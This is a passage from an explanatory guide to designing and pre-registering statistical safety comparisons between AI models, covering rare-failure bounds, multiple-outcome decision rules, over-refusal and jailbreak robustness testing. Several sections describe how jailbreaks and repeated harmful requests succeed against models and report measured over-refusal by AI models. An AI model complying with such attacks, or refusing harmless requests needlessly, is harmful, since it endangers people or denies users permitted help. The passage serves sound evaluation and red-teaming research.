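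Whether 10,000 responses to 100 prompts are enough depends partly on what the study is trying to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

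If the developer only wants to know about those 100 prompts, repeated responses to them are the right evidence. But a release decision nearly always concerns the wider population of prompts, since users will send prompts that aren't in the test. The plan should specify whether the estimate is for the fixed set or the wider population, because the same data give a much narrower interval for the fixed set.

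NIST also recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*. These describe the odds of a given result on each question as a combination of the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. NIST applied them to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages and had narrower intervals, but the method requires extra assumptions about the data.

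A mixed model can also show whether to add more questions or collect more answers to each one, because it separates the variation between questions from the inconsistency within them. In NIST's analysis, language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the task about tables of data, they were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. A test like that needs more questions, while the other task would benefit more from repeated answers.

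For a safety comparison, the mixed model has to let the gap between the two language models vary from prompt to prompt. If it assumes a constant gap, the gap will look small and precisely measured even when the candidate has a few severe weaknesses. Rare failures also make the mixed model's assumed distribution hard to check, because most prompts produce no unsafe responses. Clustered standard errors are probably the better main analysis, with a mixed model as a registered check, but they need a good number of clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that even clustered intervals were unreliable on small data sets.

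### What zero failures can show

If a model responds safely to all 2,000 prompts, its unsafe rate could still be above zero. A model with a true rate p gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) = 0.15%

The bound is approximately 3/n. With the 60,000 harmful requests a year assumed earlier, a rate of 0.15% would mean 90 unsafe responses a year. If the judge catches only 90% of unsafe responses, the bound rises to about 0.17%.

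Clustering weakens the result much more. If the 2,000 responses consist of 20 responses to each of 100 prompts, the developer has seen no failure on 100 prompts. The upper bound on the share of similar prompts that would produce a failure within 20 attempts is about 3%.

### Intervals that work near zero

The usual interval for a rate adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n], where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the sample size. With zero failures the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model could never fail. With one failure the interval has some width, but its upper end is still too low.

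The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every rate p for which the observed rate is within z standard errors, and at zero failures its upper end is z² / (n + z²). The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities, as in the calculation for zero failures. These are the one-sided upper 95% bounds for 2,000 independent prompts:

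| Unsafe responses | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 0.29% | 0.37% | 0.39% |
| 60 | 3.63% | 3.69% | 3.71% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested such methods on simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They consider the approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but their simulated models had success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For rare failures, the number of failures matters more than the number of questions. If a model's true unsafe rate is 0.1%, it has a 13.5% chance of producing no failures in 2,000 prompts. The normal approximation's upper bound is then zero, so the bound is too low 13.5% of the time, when it should be too low at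 most 5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. But Clopper–Pearson makes sense for each model's unsafe rate when the purpose is to limit harm, because it is then better for the bound to err on the high side. A Bayesian interval with a flat prior gives almost the same bound at zero failures (0.15%).

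Comparing two models raises the same problem. If there are no discordant pairs, the paired standard error is zero and the candidate passes at any margin, even after a test on ten prompts. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, derived a *score test* that works in this case. It calculates the standard error as if the candidate really were worse by the margin. With no discordant pairs, the candidate passes only if

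n > z² × (1 − m) / m

At a one-sided 5% level, that takes 268 prompts for a margin of 1 pp and about 2,700 for 0.1 pp.

In Tango's simulations, older tests with a nominal 5% rate of wrongly passing an inferior treatment did so in up to 18.7% of trials with 30 pairs, and in almost 9% with 80. The rates were highest when all the discordant pairs favoured the same treatment. The rate for Tango's score test stayed between 3.6% and 5.3%. The choice of test makes little difference when there are plenty of discordant pairs. In the running example, it changes z from −1.05 to −1.04. Nobody knows beforehand how many discordant pairs there will be, so it is safest to register Tango's test and interval, at least when the prompts are independent.

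Testing for the rarest failures takes many prompts. For example, showing that a model's unsafe rate is below 0.01% requires about 30,000 independent prompts without a single failure. A model whose true rate was half that limit would pass only about 22% of the time. Allowing one failure raises its chance of passing, but the test then needs about 47,400 prompts.

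## Comparing several safety properties at once

The calculations so far have used one unsafe rate, but "safer" can mean many things. A model may help with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, deceive its users, treat groups of people unequally or be vulnerable to jailbreaks. A candidate can improve on some of these and get worse on others. Each property can have its own margin and verdict, but the plan must also say how the verdicts combine into one decision. Otherwise the developer can see the results first and then argue for whichever way of combining them favours release.

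### Blocking on any failure, or requiring every pass

Suppose the developer tests ten properties and will release the candidate unless it is significantly worse on at least one. If the two models are equally safe, each one-sided 5% test raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The chance that at least one of ten independent tests does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The usual remedy is *Bonferroni's correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.5% per test, the overall risk of a false alarm falls to about 5%. But the correction also makes real declines in safety harder to detect. With 2,000 prompts per property and disagreement on 4.5% of them, the chance of detecting that the candidate is 1 percentage point worse on one property falls from 68% to 32%. A developer could therefore make release easier by adding properties that nobody worries about.

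The alternative is to require the candidate to pass a non-inferiority test on every property. This rule needs no correction, for the same reason that TOST doesn't. A candidate that is worse by the margin on deception passes the deception test at most 5% of the time, and having to pass nine other tests can only lower its chances. The cost falls on acceptable candidates. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an equally safe model passes all ten with probability

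0.80¹⁰ = 11%

With the 68% power that 2,000 prompts give in the running example, the figure is only 2%.

In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) solve this problem for experiments at Spotify. They divide the permitted risk of a false negative by the number of tests and leave the significance level unchanged. For 80% power overall across ten tests, each test is allowed a 2% risk and so needs 98% power. This raises z_β in the sample size formula from 0.84 to 2.05, which increases the required sample from 2,780 to about 6,160 prompts per property.

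An acceptable change is less likely to fail at least one of several tests when their results are correlated. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated five non-inferiority tests with 80% power each. An acceptable change passed all five 33% of the time when the measures were independent and 77% of the time when they were almost perfectly correlated. A safety comparison usually uses different prompts for each property, which makes the chance errors independent, so the developer should plan for the lower figure.

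Each test should keep its 5% limit on the risk of passing a candidate that is worse by the margin, because a serious loss on even one property is enough to hurt people. With that limit, a candidate that is worse by the margin on two independent properties would pass both tests only 0.25% of the time. Allowing a 22% risk on each test would raise that figure to about 5%, but a candidate that is worse on only one property could then pass 22% of the time.

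Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to protect a measure formally when doing so would require too many users. If they still consider that measure in the decision, they haven't controlled the risk of making the wrong decision.

Spotify's full rule requires a significant improvement on at least one measure, non-inferiority on every protected measure, no significant deterioration on any measure and no failed validity check. It would therefore block a candidate that is "worse, but within the margin", which the developer would release under the earlier table for a single outcome. This protects against margins that are too wide, but it also makes a large test riskier for the developer than a small one, because a large test is more likely to detect a small deterioration.

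Panossian took the all-must-pass rule to an extreme in the August 2026 study of whether the layout of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. The study isn't about safety, but its design is relevant. Panossian registered 27 criteria and required each to hold under two scoring methods and in two stages, for 108 conditions in total. Some of the criteria were meant to rule out misleading successes. A layout might make programs built from the same theory easier to match up only by making all the other programs less similar to them, so the plan also required the matching programs to become more alike.

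Only 19 of the 108 conditions held, so the verdict was "not supported". Under the plan, a strong result could not make up for a missing one. In the second stage, for example, one layout brought matching programs closer together with a p-value of 0.0013, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 for the study's 20 tests. But the same effect was 0.07 under the other scoring method, below the required 0.15.

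Panossian noticed afterwards that the two scoring methods may not be on comparable scales, in which case a single threshold of 0.15 was a poor choice. The hypothesis would have failed anyway, since most of the other conditions failed too. Anyone who registers a long list of conditions should first check on simulated data that a good candidate could meet them. Even if 108 independent conditions each held 99% of the time, they would all hold together only about a third of the time.

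### Corrections for separate claims

A correction for multiple tests is necessary when success on any one test would be enough to support a claim. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of an ineffective drug tested on ten independent outcomes, each at a one-sided 2.5% significance level. The chance of at least one false success is about 22%.

Suppose the developer would like to claim that the candidate is safer on any of four properties, and superiority tests give the p-values below. The last four columns show which claims each method allows at 5%:

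| Property, in registered order | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | False discovery rate | Ordered testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.030 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | 0.004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | 0.200 | No | No | No | No |
| Resistance to attack | 0.015 | No | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

*Holm's correction* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni's, it limits the chance of making any false claim to 5%, but it often allows more true claims. It suits a developer who will publish separate claims about individual properties. Schultzberg and colleagues still prefer Bonferroni's because Holm's complicates the sample size calculation and the confidence intervals. Bonferroni's is therefore a good choice when readers need to know how large each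 improvement is.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false claims among all claims made. The standard way to control it with four p-values is to sort them from smallest to largest, compare them in order with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, find the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and accept that claim and all those with smaller p-values. This procedure is useful for screening a long list of possible problems when somebody will check the findings later. It is too lenient for a release decision because it allows some false claims by design.

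*Ordered testing* gives each test the full 5% but stops at the first failure. It suits claims with a clear order of priority, such as showing first that harmful compliance has not risen and only then that needless refusals have fallen. The order can change which properties get tested. In the table, the developer never tests resistance to attack, despite its p-value of 0.015, because the test for bias came first and failed.

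A developer with one main question can instead name a single *primary outcome* and test it at the full 5% significance level. The other outcomes can be exploratory, and the FDA requires no correction for these because they don't support definitive conclusions. But one primary outcome is rarely enough for a release decision, since the candidate could get much worse on the other outcomes.

Comparing more than two models also increases the number of tests; four models, for example, make six pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) puts the chance of finding at least one false difference among those six at 26% if the tests are independent, and at about 19% in a simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten models, which make 45 pairs, and lowered the significance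 threshold to 0.05/45, or about 0.0011.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking. It corrects for all 36 pairs of models, and three of the eight gaps are not significant.

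A similar problem arises when a developer tests several candidates and releases whichever passes. If ten candidates were all worse by the margin on some property, each could have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes could reach 40%. The all-must-pass rule doesn't prevent this, so the plan should divide the significance level among the candidates.

### Searching for unknown weaknesses

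Researchers cannot pre-register a test for a weakness they haven't thought of. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had AI agents search for patterns in another model's behaviour. For example, the agents looked for dishes whose recipes the model makes longer in French than in English, and for scenes in which it mostly draws right-handed people. Agents could search for safety harms in the same way. The researchers then retested every reported pattern on 100 new queries.

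Agents that relied on their own judgement were unreliable. Averaged over the tasks, each method had a false discovery rate of roughly 40% or more. One agent only asked a model about its weaknesses, then concluded that the model completed intricate symmetrical images correctly less than 90% of the time. When retested, the model succeeded 99 times out of 100.

Madras and colleagues first added a filter called eBH, which uses the e-values described earlier. The agent spends half its queries searching and half testing what it found. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, the filter accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

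k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (k × α)

With ten hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 100, while five findings need at least 20 each. The filter lowered the false discovery rate to about the target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries.

Their own method, DISCO, makes the agent commit to a statistical test and a baseline for each hypothesis before sending any queries about it, and the agent can't change either in later rounds. In the stricter version, the part of the system that chooses what to test next never sees the model's responses, only a rough band for the strength of the evidence. These restrictions allow the final threshold to depend on how many hypotheses the agent actually tested, instead of the most it might have tested. With a 10% target, DISCO averaged 7.1 true patterns per run on the text tasks, compared with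 4.4 for a similar method that fixes the number of hypotheses in advance. About 1% or less of DISCO's discoveries were false.

Madras and colleagues say that each hypothesis "pre-registers" its test. This step happens inside the software and is not a dated public record, but it does stop the agent from picking the test that suits the data. A weakness found this way is a finding about one model. To claim that the candidate has the weakness more often than the reference, the developer should register a comparison on new prompts.

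### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A model that refuses every request would pass any test of harmful compliance, but it would be useless. A plan should therefore normally make *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, a primary outcome alongside harmful compliance.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 models with downloadable weights. Across the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so neither rate can stand in for the other. Here are five of the models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests that look dangerous:

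| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Falcon complies with harmful requests slightly less often than Qwen, so it ranks higher on that measure alone, but it refuses harmless requests about twelve times as often. Airavata does badly on both measures, so frequent refusals don't guarantee protection against harmful requests.

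The candidate should therefore have to pass a non-inferiority test on each outcome. Each test needs 90% power to give 80% power overall, so the running example needs about 3,850 prompts of each kind instead of 2,780. The margin for over-refusal can usually be wider, because most needless refusals do less damage than helping with a crime.

The plan also has to define a refusal. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares two ways of making a model safer, using harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Ordinary safety training raised the rate of full refusals from 26% to 40%, while the paper's own method raised it only to 30%. But the paper's method also partially refused 10% of prompts, compared with 1% for ordinary training. If partial refusals count, the totals are almost equal, at 40% for the paper's method and 41% for ordinary training. Either definition is defensible, since these partial refusals were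 often long responses that might still be useful, but the paper's method has a clear advantage only if partial refusals are excluded.

When a test set mislabels harmless prompts as harmful, a model that over-refuses gets a better safety score than one that sensibly answers them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

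### Composite scores

A composite score combines several outcomes into one number, which avoids contradictory results but lets an improvement on a mild harm offset a decline on a severe one. Suppose the score averages the rates of unsafe responses for insults and for help with weapons. The reference model has rates of 10% and 0.1%, and the candidate has rates of 8% and 1.1%. The average falls from 5.05% to 4.55%, so the candidate looks safer even though it helps with weapons eleven times as often.

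If help with weapons counts more than twice as much as insults, the verdict reverses. Someone who sets the weights after seeing the results can therefore choose the verdict. Registering the weights beforehand prevents that, but under any fixed weights a large enough drop in insults still makes up for some extra help with weapons. A composite score is therefore reasonable for mild harms that the developer is willing to trade against one another, but grave harms need their own tests and margins.

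Averages over groups of people can hide a high rate for one group, too. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Airavata's harmful compliance reached 9% on prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model they tested. Pooling can also hide effects in opposite directions.

The *F1 score* is a common composite for refusals. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses it to combine the share of harmful requests that a model refuses (recall) with the share of its refusals that were justified (precision):

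F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two models can have the same F1 score even when few people would consider them equally safe. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. A model that answers every harmless request and helps with half of the harmful ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which also gives an F1 score of 0.67.

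Drug trials offer a stricter way to combine outcomes. In the FDA's example, a diabetes patient counts as responding to treatment only if blood sugar control becomes normal and episodes of low blood sugar stop. A developer could pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one, and count a success only when the model refuses the harmful one and answers the harmless one. A model that refuses everything would then score zero. But this measure treats both kinds of failure as equally bad, so it should supplement the two separate tests.

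### The worst case over many attacks

Attackers look for whatever works, so an average over attacks can badly understate the danger. If 19 jailbreaks always fail and a twentieth always succeeds, the average attack success rate is 5%, but anyone who knows the twentieth can get what they want. The worst case is therefore a better measure of robustness, though it is harder to estimate.

The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 100 separate prompts. The highest observed rate will average about 16% by chance alone. With only five attacks, it would average about 14%. If the developer tried 20 attacks on the candidate and five on the reference, the candidate would therefore look about 2 percentage points worse even if the two were equally robust. The extra attacks may also include one with a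 higher true success rate, which would widen the gap further.

The developer therefore has to test both models with the same attacks. To remove the upward bias, the developer can use half the prompts to find each model's worst attack and the other half to estimate that attack's success rate. It can instead require non-inferiority on every attack, which is an all-must-pass rule and needs no correction. An absolute ceiling on the worst attack's success rate is also an all-must-pass rule, because the worst rate is below 15% only if every rate is. All of these methods cover only the attacks that the developer tested.

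The number of tries per prompt matters just as much. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a jailbreak called generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of prompts and another, called GCG, on 31%. For generation exploitation, the researchers collected 392 responses to each prompt and scored the most promising one, but for GCG they collected only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would produce at least one success in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which jailbreak is better.

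Simply repeating a harmful request can be a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, though it used a different judge.

Even when the number of tries is the same for both models, it can determine which one looks safer. Suppose one model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 2% chance of failing on every prompt:

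| Tries per prompt | Always fails on 2% of prompts | 2% chance on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |

The developer should choose the number of tries to match how persistent real attackers are likely to be, and also report the single-try rate.

Judges can distort these comparisons too. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. The validity check on the judge should therefore cover false alarms as well as missed failures.

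Finally, the attacks may favour one model. Attackers develop many jailbreaks through repeated trials against a particular model. If they practised only on the reference, the candidate may look more robust than it is. The plan must specify the attack procedure and should give attackers the same number of practice attempts against each model.

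## Writing and registering the plan

The statistical part of a plan fixes how to compare two unsafe rates. The rest has to fix what those rates measure, because an unsafe rate depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that it also depends on how testers try to elicit harm, how they score responses, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample. A developer who registers only the margin, the test and the number of prompts can still vary these choices in search of a favourable result.

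### How many choices there are

Vaccaro lists 31 choices of this kind, in seven groups. The right-hand column shows how each group could tilt a safety comparison:

| Group | Choices in Vaccaro's catalogue | Example in a safety comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, sampling settings, computing budget, fine-tuned or not | Using an old, weak build of the reference |
| Surrounding software | Memory, tools, system messages, number of agents, request timing | Filtering only the candidate's output |
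| Prompts | Wording, examples, length, retrieved documents, order | Keeping the wording that the candidate refuses most often |
| Design | Tasks, test items, number of samples | Dropping a category of request after a bad result |
| Handling of responses | Parsing, refusals, validity rules, retries | Treating an unsafe response as an error and trying again |
| Analysis | Outcome, aggregation, test, adjustments, number of measures, exclusions | Switching from the worst of five responses to the average |
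| Reporting | Selective reporting, hypotheses formed afterwards, hidden pilots | Publishing the scores of one judge out of five |

Vaccaro's anchoring experiment shows how much such choices can matter. Its 2,430 combinations came from nine models in three families, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. Each combination produced a score on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below zero to above 1.0. A careful researcher would average over the questions and the sizes of anchor, which account for some of that spread, but would still have 162 combinations to choose from. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models that happen to agree and present them as proof that the finding generalises.

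To prevent this, Vaccaro's template has researchers list every variant they will test and report the results for all of them. A developer who wants to show that a safety result holds under three system prompts must name the three beforehand and publish all three results.

### Models, settings and odd responses

Companies update models without renaming them, so a product name doesn't identify a model. Vaccaro's template asks for the exact model version, the interface version and the date of access. For a model with downloadable weights, it also asks for a digital fingerprint of the file and details of any compression. The company that hosts the model matters too. *Best Practice*, guidance published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that hosts may run the same model with different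 compression or limits on input length. It also notes that responses can vary even at a temperature of zero.

The plan should quote the system prompt in full, list the tools, filters, memory, maximum response length and reasoning effort, and specify whether the two models share these settings. If the question is whether users will be less safe after the switch, each model should run as it does in deployment, with its own system prompt and filters. If the claim is about the models themselves, both should run with the same system prompt and either the same filters or none. The candidate could be safer in one comparison and less safe in the other, so the developer shouldn't run both and then choose between the results.

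Some settings have little effect under one scoring rule and a large effect under another. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. A plan that registers the temperature but not the number of tries therefore leaves open a choice that can greatly affect the result.

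The plan also needs a rule for blank and blocked responses. If the candidate's filter replaces a response with an error message, that is a safe outcome on a harmful request but a needless refusal on a harmless one. Software that discards error messages would hide both. Retries can also be unfair, because if only the candidate times out, it gets a second chance to respond safely that the other model doesn't.

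### Judges and auditors

Many safety tests use conversations instead of single prompts. One language model, the *auditor*, plays the user and probes for bad behaviour. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied how much the result depends on the auditor and on the judge, which grades the conversations. They built SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations that have no ready-made safety test in their language. The judge gives each conversation a severity grade from 0 to 4, and the tool converts the average to a score out of 100.

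They tried different models in all three roles on eight Norwegian scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. Half of the models under test were copies that no longer refused harmful requests. The researchers measured each factor's influence with *partial η²*, which compares the variation due to that factor with the variation that no factor explains. It runs from 0 to 1, and the figures for different factors need not add up to 1:

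| Factor | With local models only | With GPT-5 added as auditor and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that the judge affects absolute scores more than comparisons made under one fixed setup. A strict judge lowers both models' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect. The auditor's effect doesn't cancel in this way, because different auditors provoke different behaviour.

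The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers based it on the pattern of disagreement between reliable judges, who mostly differed by one grade, and didn't measure how much disagreement remained in the comparisons. A judge's errors also don't cancel out when they differ between models. Even when errors do cancel out, a bad judge can ruin a comparison. The smallest judge gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as serious failures, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges and about 4% for GPT-5 when it graded them again.

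A stronger auditor isn't always better. When GPT-5 was the auditor, it pushed down the scores of all the ordinary models, and the differences between them nearly vanished. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* quotes one of the researchers calling this a "Goldilocks problem", in which the auditor has to suit the abilities of the models being tested.

Kaur reaches a similar conclusion by calculation. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unacceptable model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. To get equally strong evidence from fixed prompts that elicit harm 0.1% of the time from the unacceptable model and 0.05% from the acceptable one, a tester would need about 4,400 responses with no harmful ones among them. But a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test,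 because if the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence either way.

An exception is when a strong attacker can get help with a biological weapon from both models. That matters far more than any difference between them, so the developer should judge both models against an absolute ceiling rather than weaken the attacker until a difference appears.

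SimpleAudit's results also show why the plan has to name the outcome. In a comparison on 36 scenarios, the largest version of the Norwegian model Borealis scored 6 points higher than Google's Gemma 3 of the same size and had a lower rate of critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). On the scenarios about the Norwegian language, however, its rate of critical failures was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's. The number of runs also matters, because in the eight-scenario study a single run of an ordinary model typically landed 8.3 points from the ten-run average.

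### Registering an attack procedure

A fixed list of prompts is easy to register. In an *adaptive* attack, the attacker reads each response before writing the next prompt, so most of the prompts don't exist until the test is under way. The developer has to register the procedure that will produce them.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest starting with a threat model that has three parts: what counts as success, the range of harmful goals from which the test draws, and the conditions under which attackers work. In their account, attack success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that are themselves worth comparing, and if they measure those quantities validly. For an adaptive attack, that means the plan should include:

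- the harmful goals, or the procedure for drawing them
- the attacking model's version and instructions, or the number, skills and training of the human attackers
- the attacker's access, such as whether it can see the model's reasoning or change the system prompt
- the number of conversations per goal, the number of turns in each, and the amount of practice on each model
- the point at which the attacker stops
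- what the attacker may remember from one goal to the next.

The results are still paired because the attacker pursues the same goals against both models, even though the prompts differ. The unit of analysis is the goal, regardless of how many conversations the attacker needs.

The attacker's memory between goals is the easiest item to overlook. If the attacker finds a trick on the third goal and uses it on the next 497, the test contains little more than one independent discovery, and a second campaign might never find the trick. The developer can clear the attacker's memory after every goal, which keeps the results nearly independent but makes the attacker less realistic. Or it can run several complete campaigns against each model and treat each one as a cluster.

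The program that guides the attacker should also be separate from the final judge. An attacker that gets feedback from the judge will search for any response the judge labels unsafe, including harmless responses that the judge mislabels. A model that is more prone to such responses will look less safe than it is.

Vaccaro's template allows a staged plan, in which a pilot result triggers a change that the researcher has already written down. This is a good way to set the attacker's strength. For example, the developer could plan to lower the turn limit from ten to five if the attacker succeeds on more than 80% of pilot goals against a third model. The developer then adjusts the attacker without seeing how the change affects the gap between the reference and the candidate.

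### A completed plan

The developer in the running example could have registered the following plan. Its details are invented, and it uses more than the original 2,000 prompts to give the test enough power.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the candidate unacceptably less safe than the reference, or does it refuse too many more harmless requests? |
| Models | Reference: Assistant 4, build 4.2.1. Candidate: Assistant 5, build 5.0.3. Both run uncompressed on the company's servers. |
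| Settings | Each model's own system prompt (attached) and filters, as in service. Temperature 0.7, no tools or memory, at most 1,000 tokens per response. |
| Prompts | 3,850 harmful and 3,850 harmless requests, newly written by an outside contractor. Fingerprint of the file attached. |
| Attack | None. Each request goes to each model once, as written. A separate plan covers adaptive attacks. |
| Judge | One named language model, exact version and instructions attached. It does not know which model responded. Partial help with a harmful request is unsafe. Partial refusal of a harmless one is a refusal. |
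| Odd responses | A filter message is a refusal. After a technical error, one retry. A response that is still missing or unreadable counts against the candidate but not against the reference. |
| Exclusions | None after the first response arrives. |
| Validity checks | For each model, the judge catches at least 90 of 100 pilot responses that people labelled unsafe, and flags at most 5 of 1,000 that they labelled safe. Each model has at most 9 missing responses in each set. The test detects a third model known to be less safe. |
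| Null hypotheses | The candidate's unsafe rate is higher by at least 1 pp. Its rate of needless refusals is higher by at least 2 pp. |
| Analysis | Tango's score test on each outcome, one-sided, at 5%. |
| Power | 90% for each test if the models are equally good and disagree on no more than 4.5% of harmful and 18% of harmless requests. |
| Decision | If both tests pass, release and report any loss. If either 90% interval lies wholly above its margin, reject the candidate. Otherwise keep the reference, with at most one further test, on new requests. If a validity check fails, keep the reference, fix the fault and start again with new requests. |
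| Pilot history | Four versions of the judge's instructions, tried on 300 harmful requests that are not in the test. Unsafe responses: 8 from the reference, 10 from the candidate. |
| Exploratory analysis | Results by type of request. |
| Record | Public registry, sealed until the release decision or for six months, whichever is shorter. |

If the harmful requests produced the same rates as in the running example, the upper end of the interval would be 1.06 pp. This is 0.06 pp above the margin, so the reference would stay in service. Someone would probably want to dispute a decision this close, but it would stand because the plan set the margin in advance.

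The rule for missing responses deliberately penalizes the candidate. Nine missing responses would add 0.23 pp to its unsafe rate, so the team that wants to release it has a reason to keep the software working. Excluding missing responses would reward the team for losing unsafe ones.

The pilot history shows readers roughly what the developer already believed. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Trying four versions of the judge's instructions is ordinary development work, but readers should know about it because the developer might have kept the version that favored the candidate.

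### Dating the plan and keeping the test secret

A plan needs a date that its author can't change. The methods differ in what they prove:

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | What the plan said on a given date | Whether the developer had already run the test |
| Sealed registration | The same, once the seal ends | Whether outsiders would have objected earlier |
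| Published hash | That a file revealed later is the original | Whether the developer also has hashes of other plans |
| Third-party custody | That the developer never saw the test items, if the custodian is honest and careful | Whether the items are any good |

A public registry is the best default because people can point out flaws before the test. A sealed registration, or *embargo*, is useful when publishing the plan would reveal an unreleased product or help someone prepare for the test. Sealing a plan makes selective reporting easier, though registries have some defences. According to Thomas and colleagues, the registry AsPredicted blocks submissions that are nearly identical, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public when its embargo ends.

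A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different result, and the method's design makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer publishes the fingerprint now and the file later, and anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint from the file to check that they match. The fingerprint doesn't show when it was made, so the developer has to post it somewhere that records the date, such as a registry.

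Hashes have two weaknesses here. First, if a plan follows a standard form, an outsider can hash the form with each plausible margin filled in and see which result matches the published hash. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. Second, a developer could publish dozens of hashes and later reveal the file behind only one, so a hash is far more convincing in a registry that numbers all of a developer's entries.

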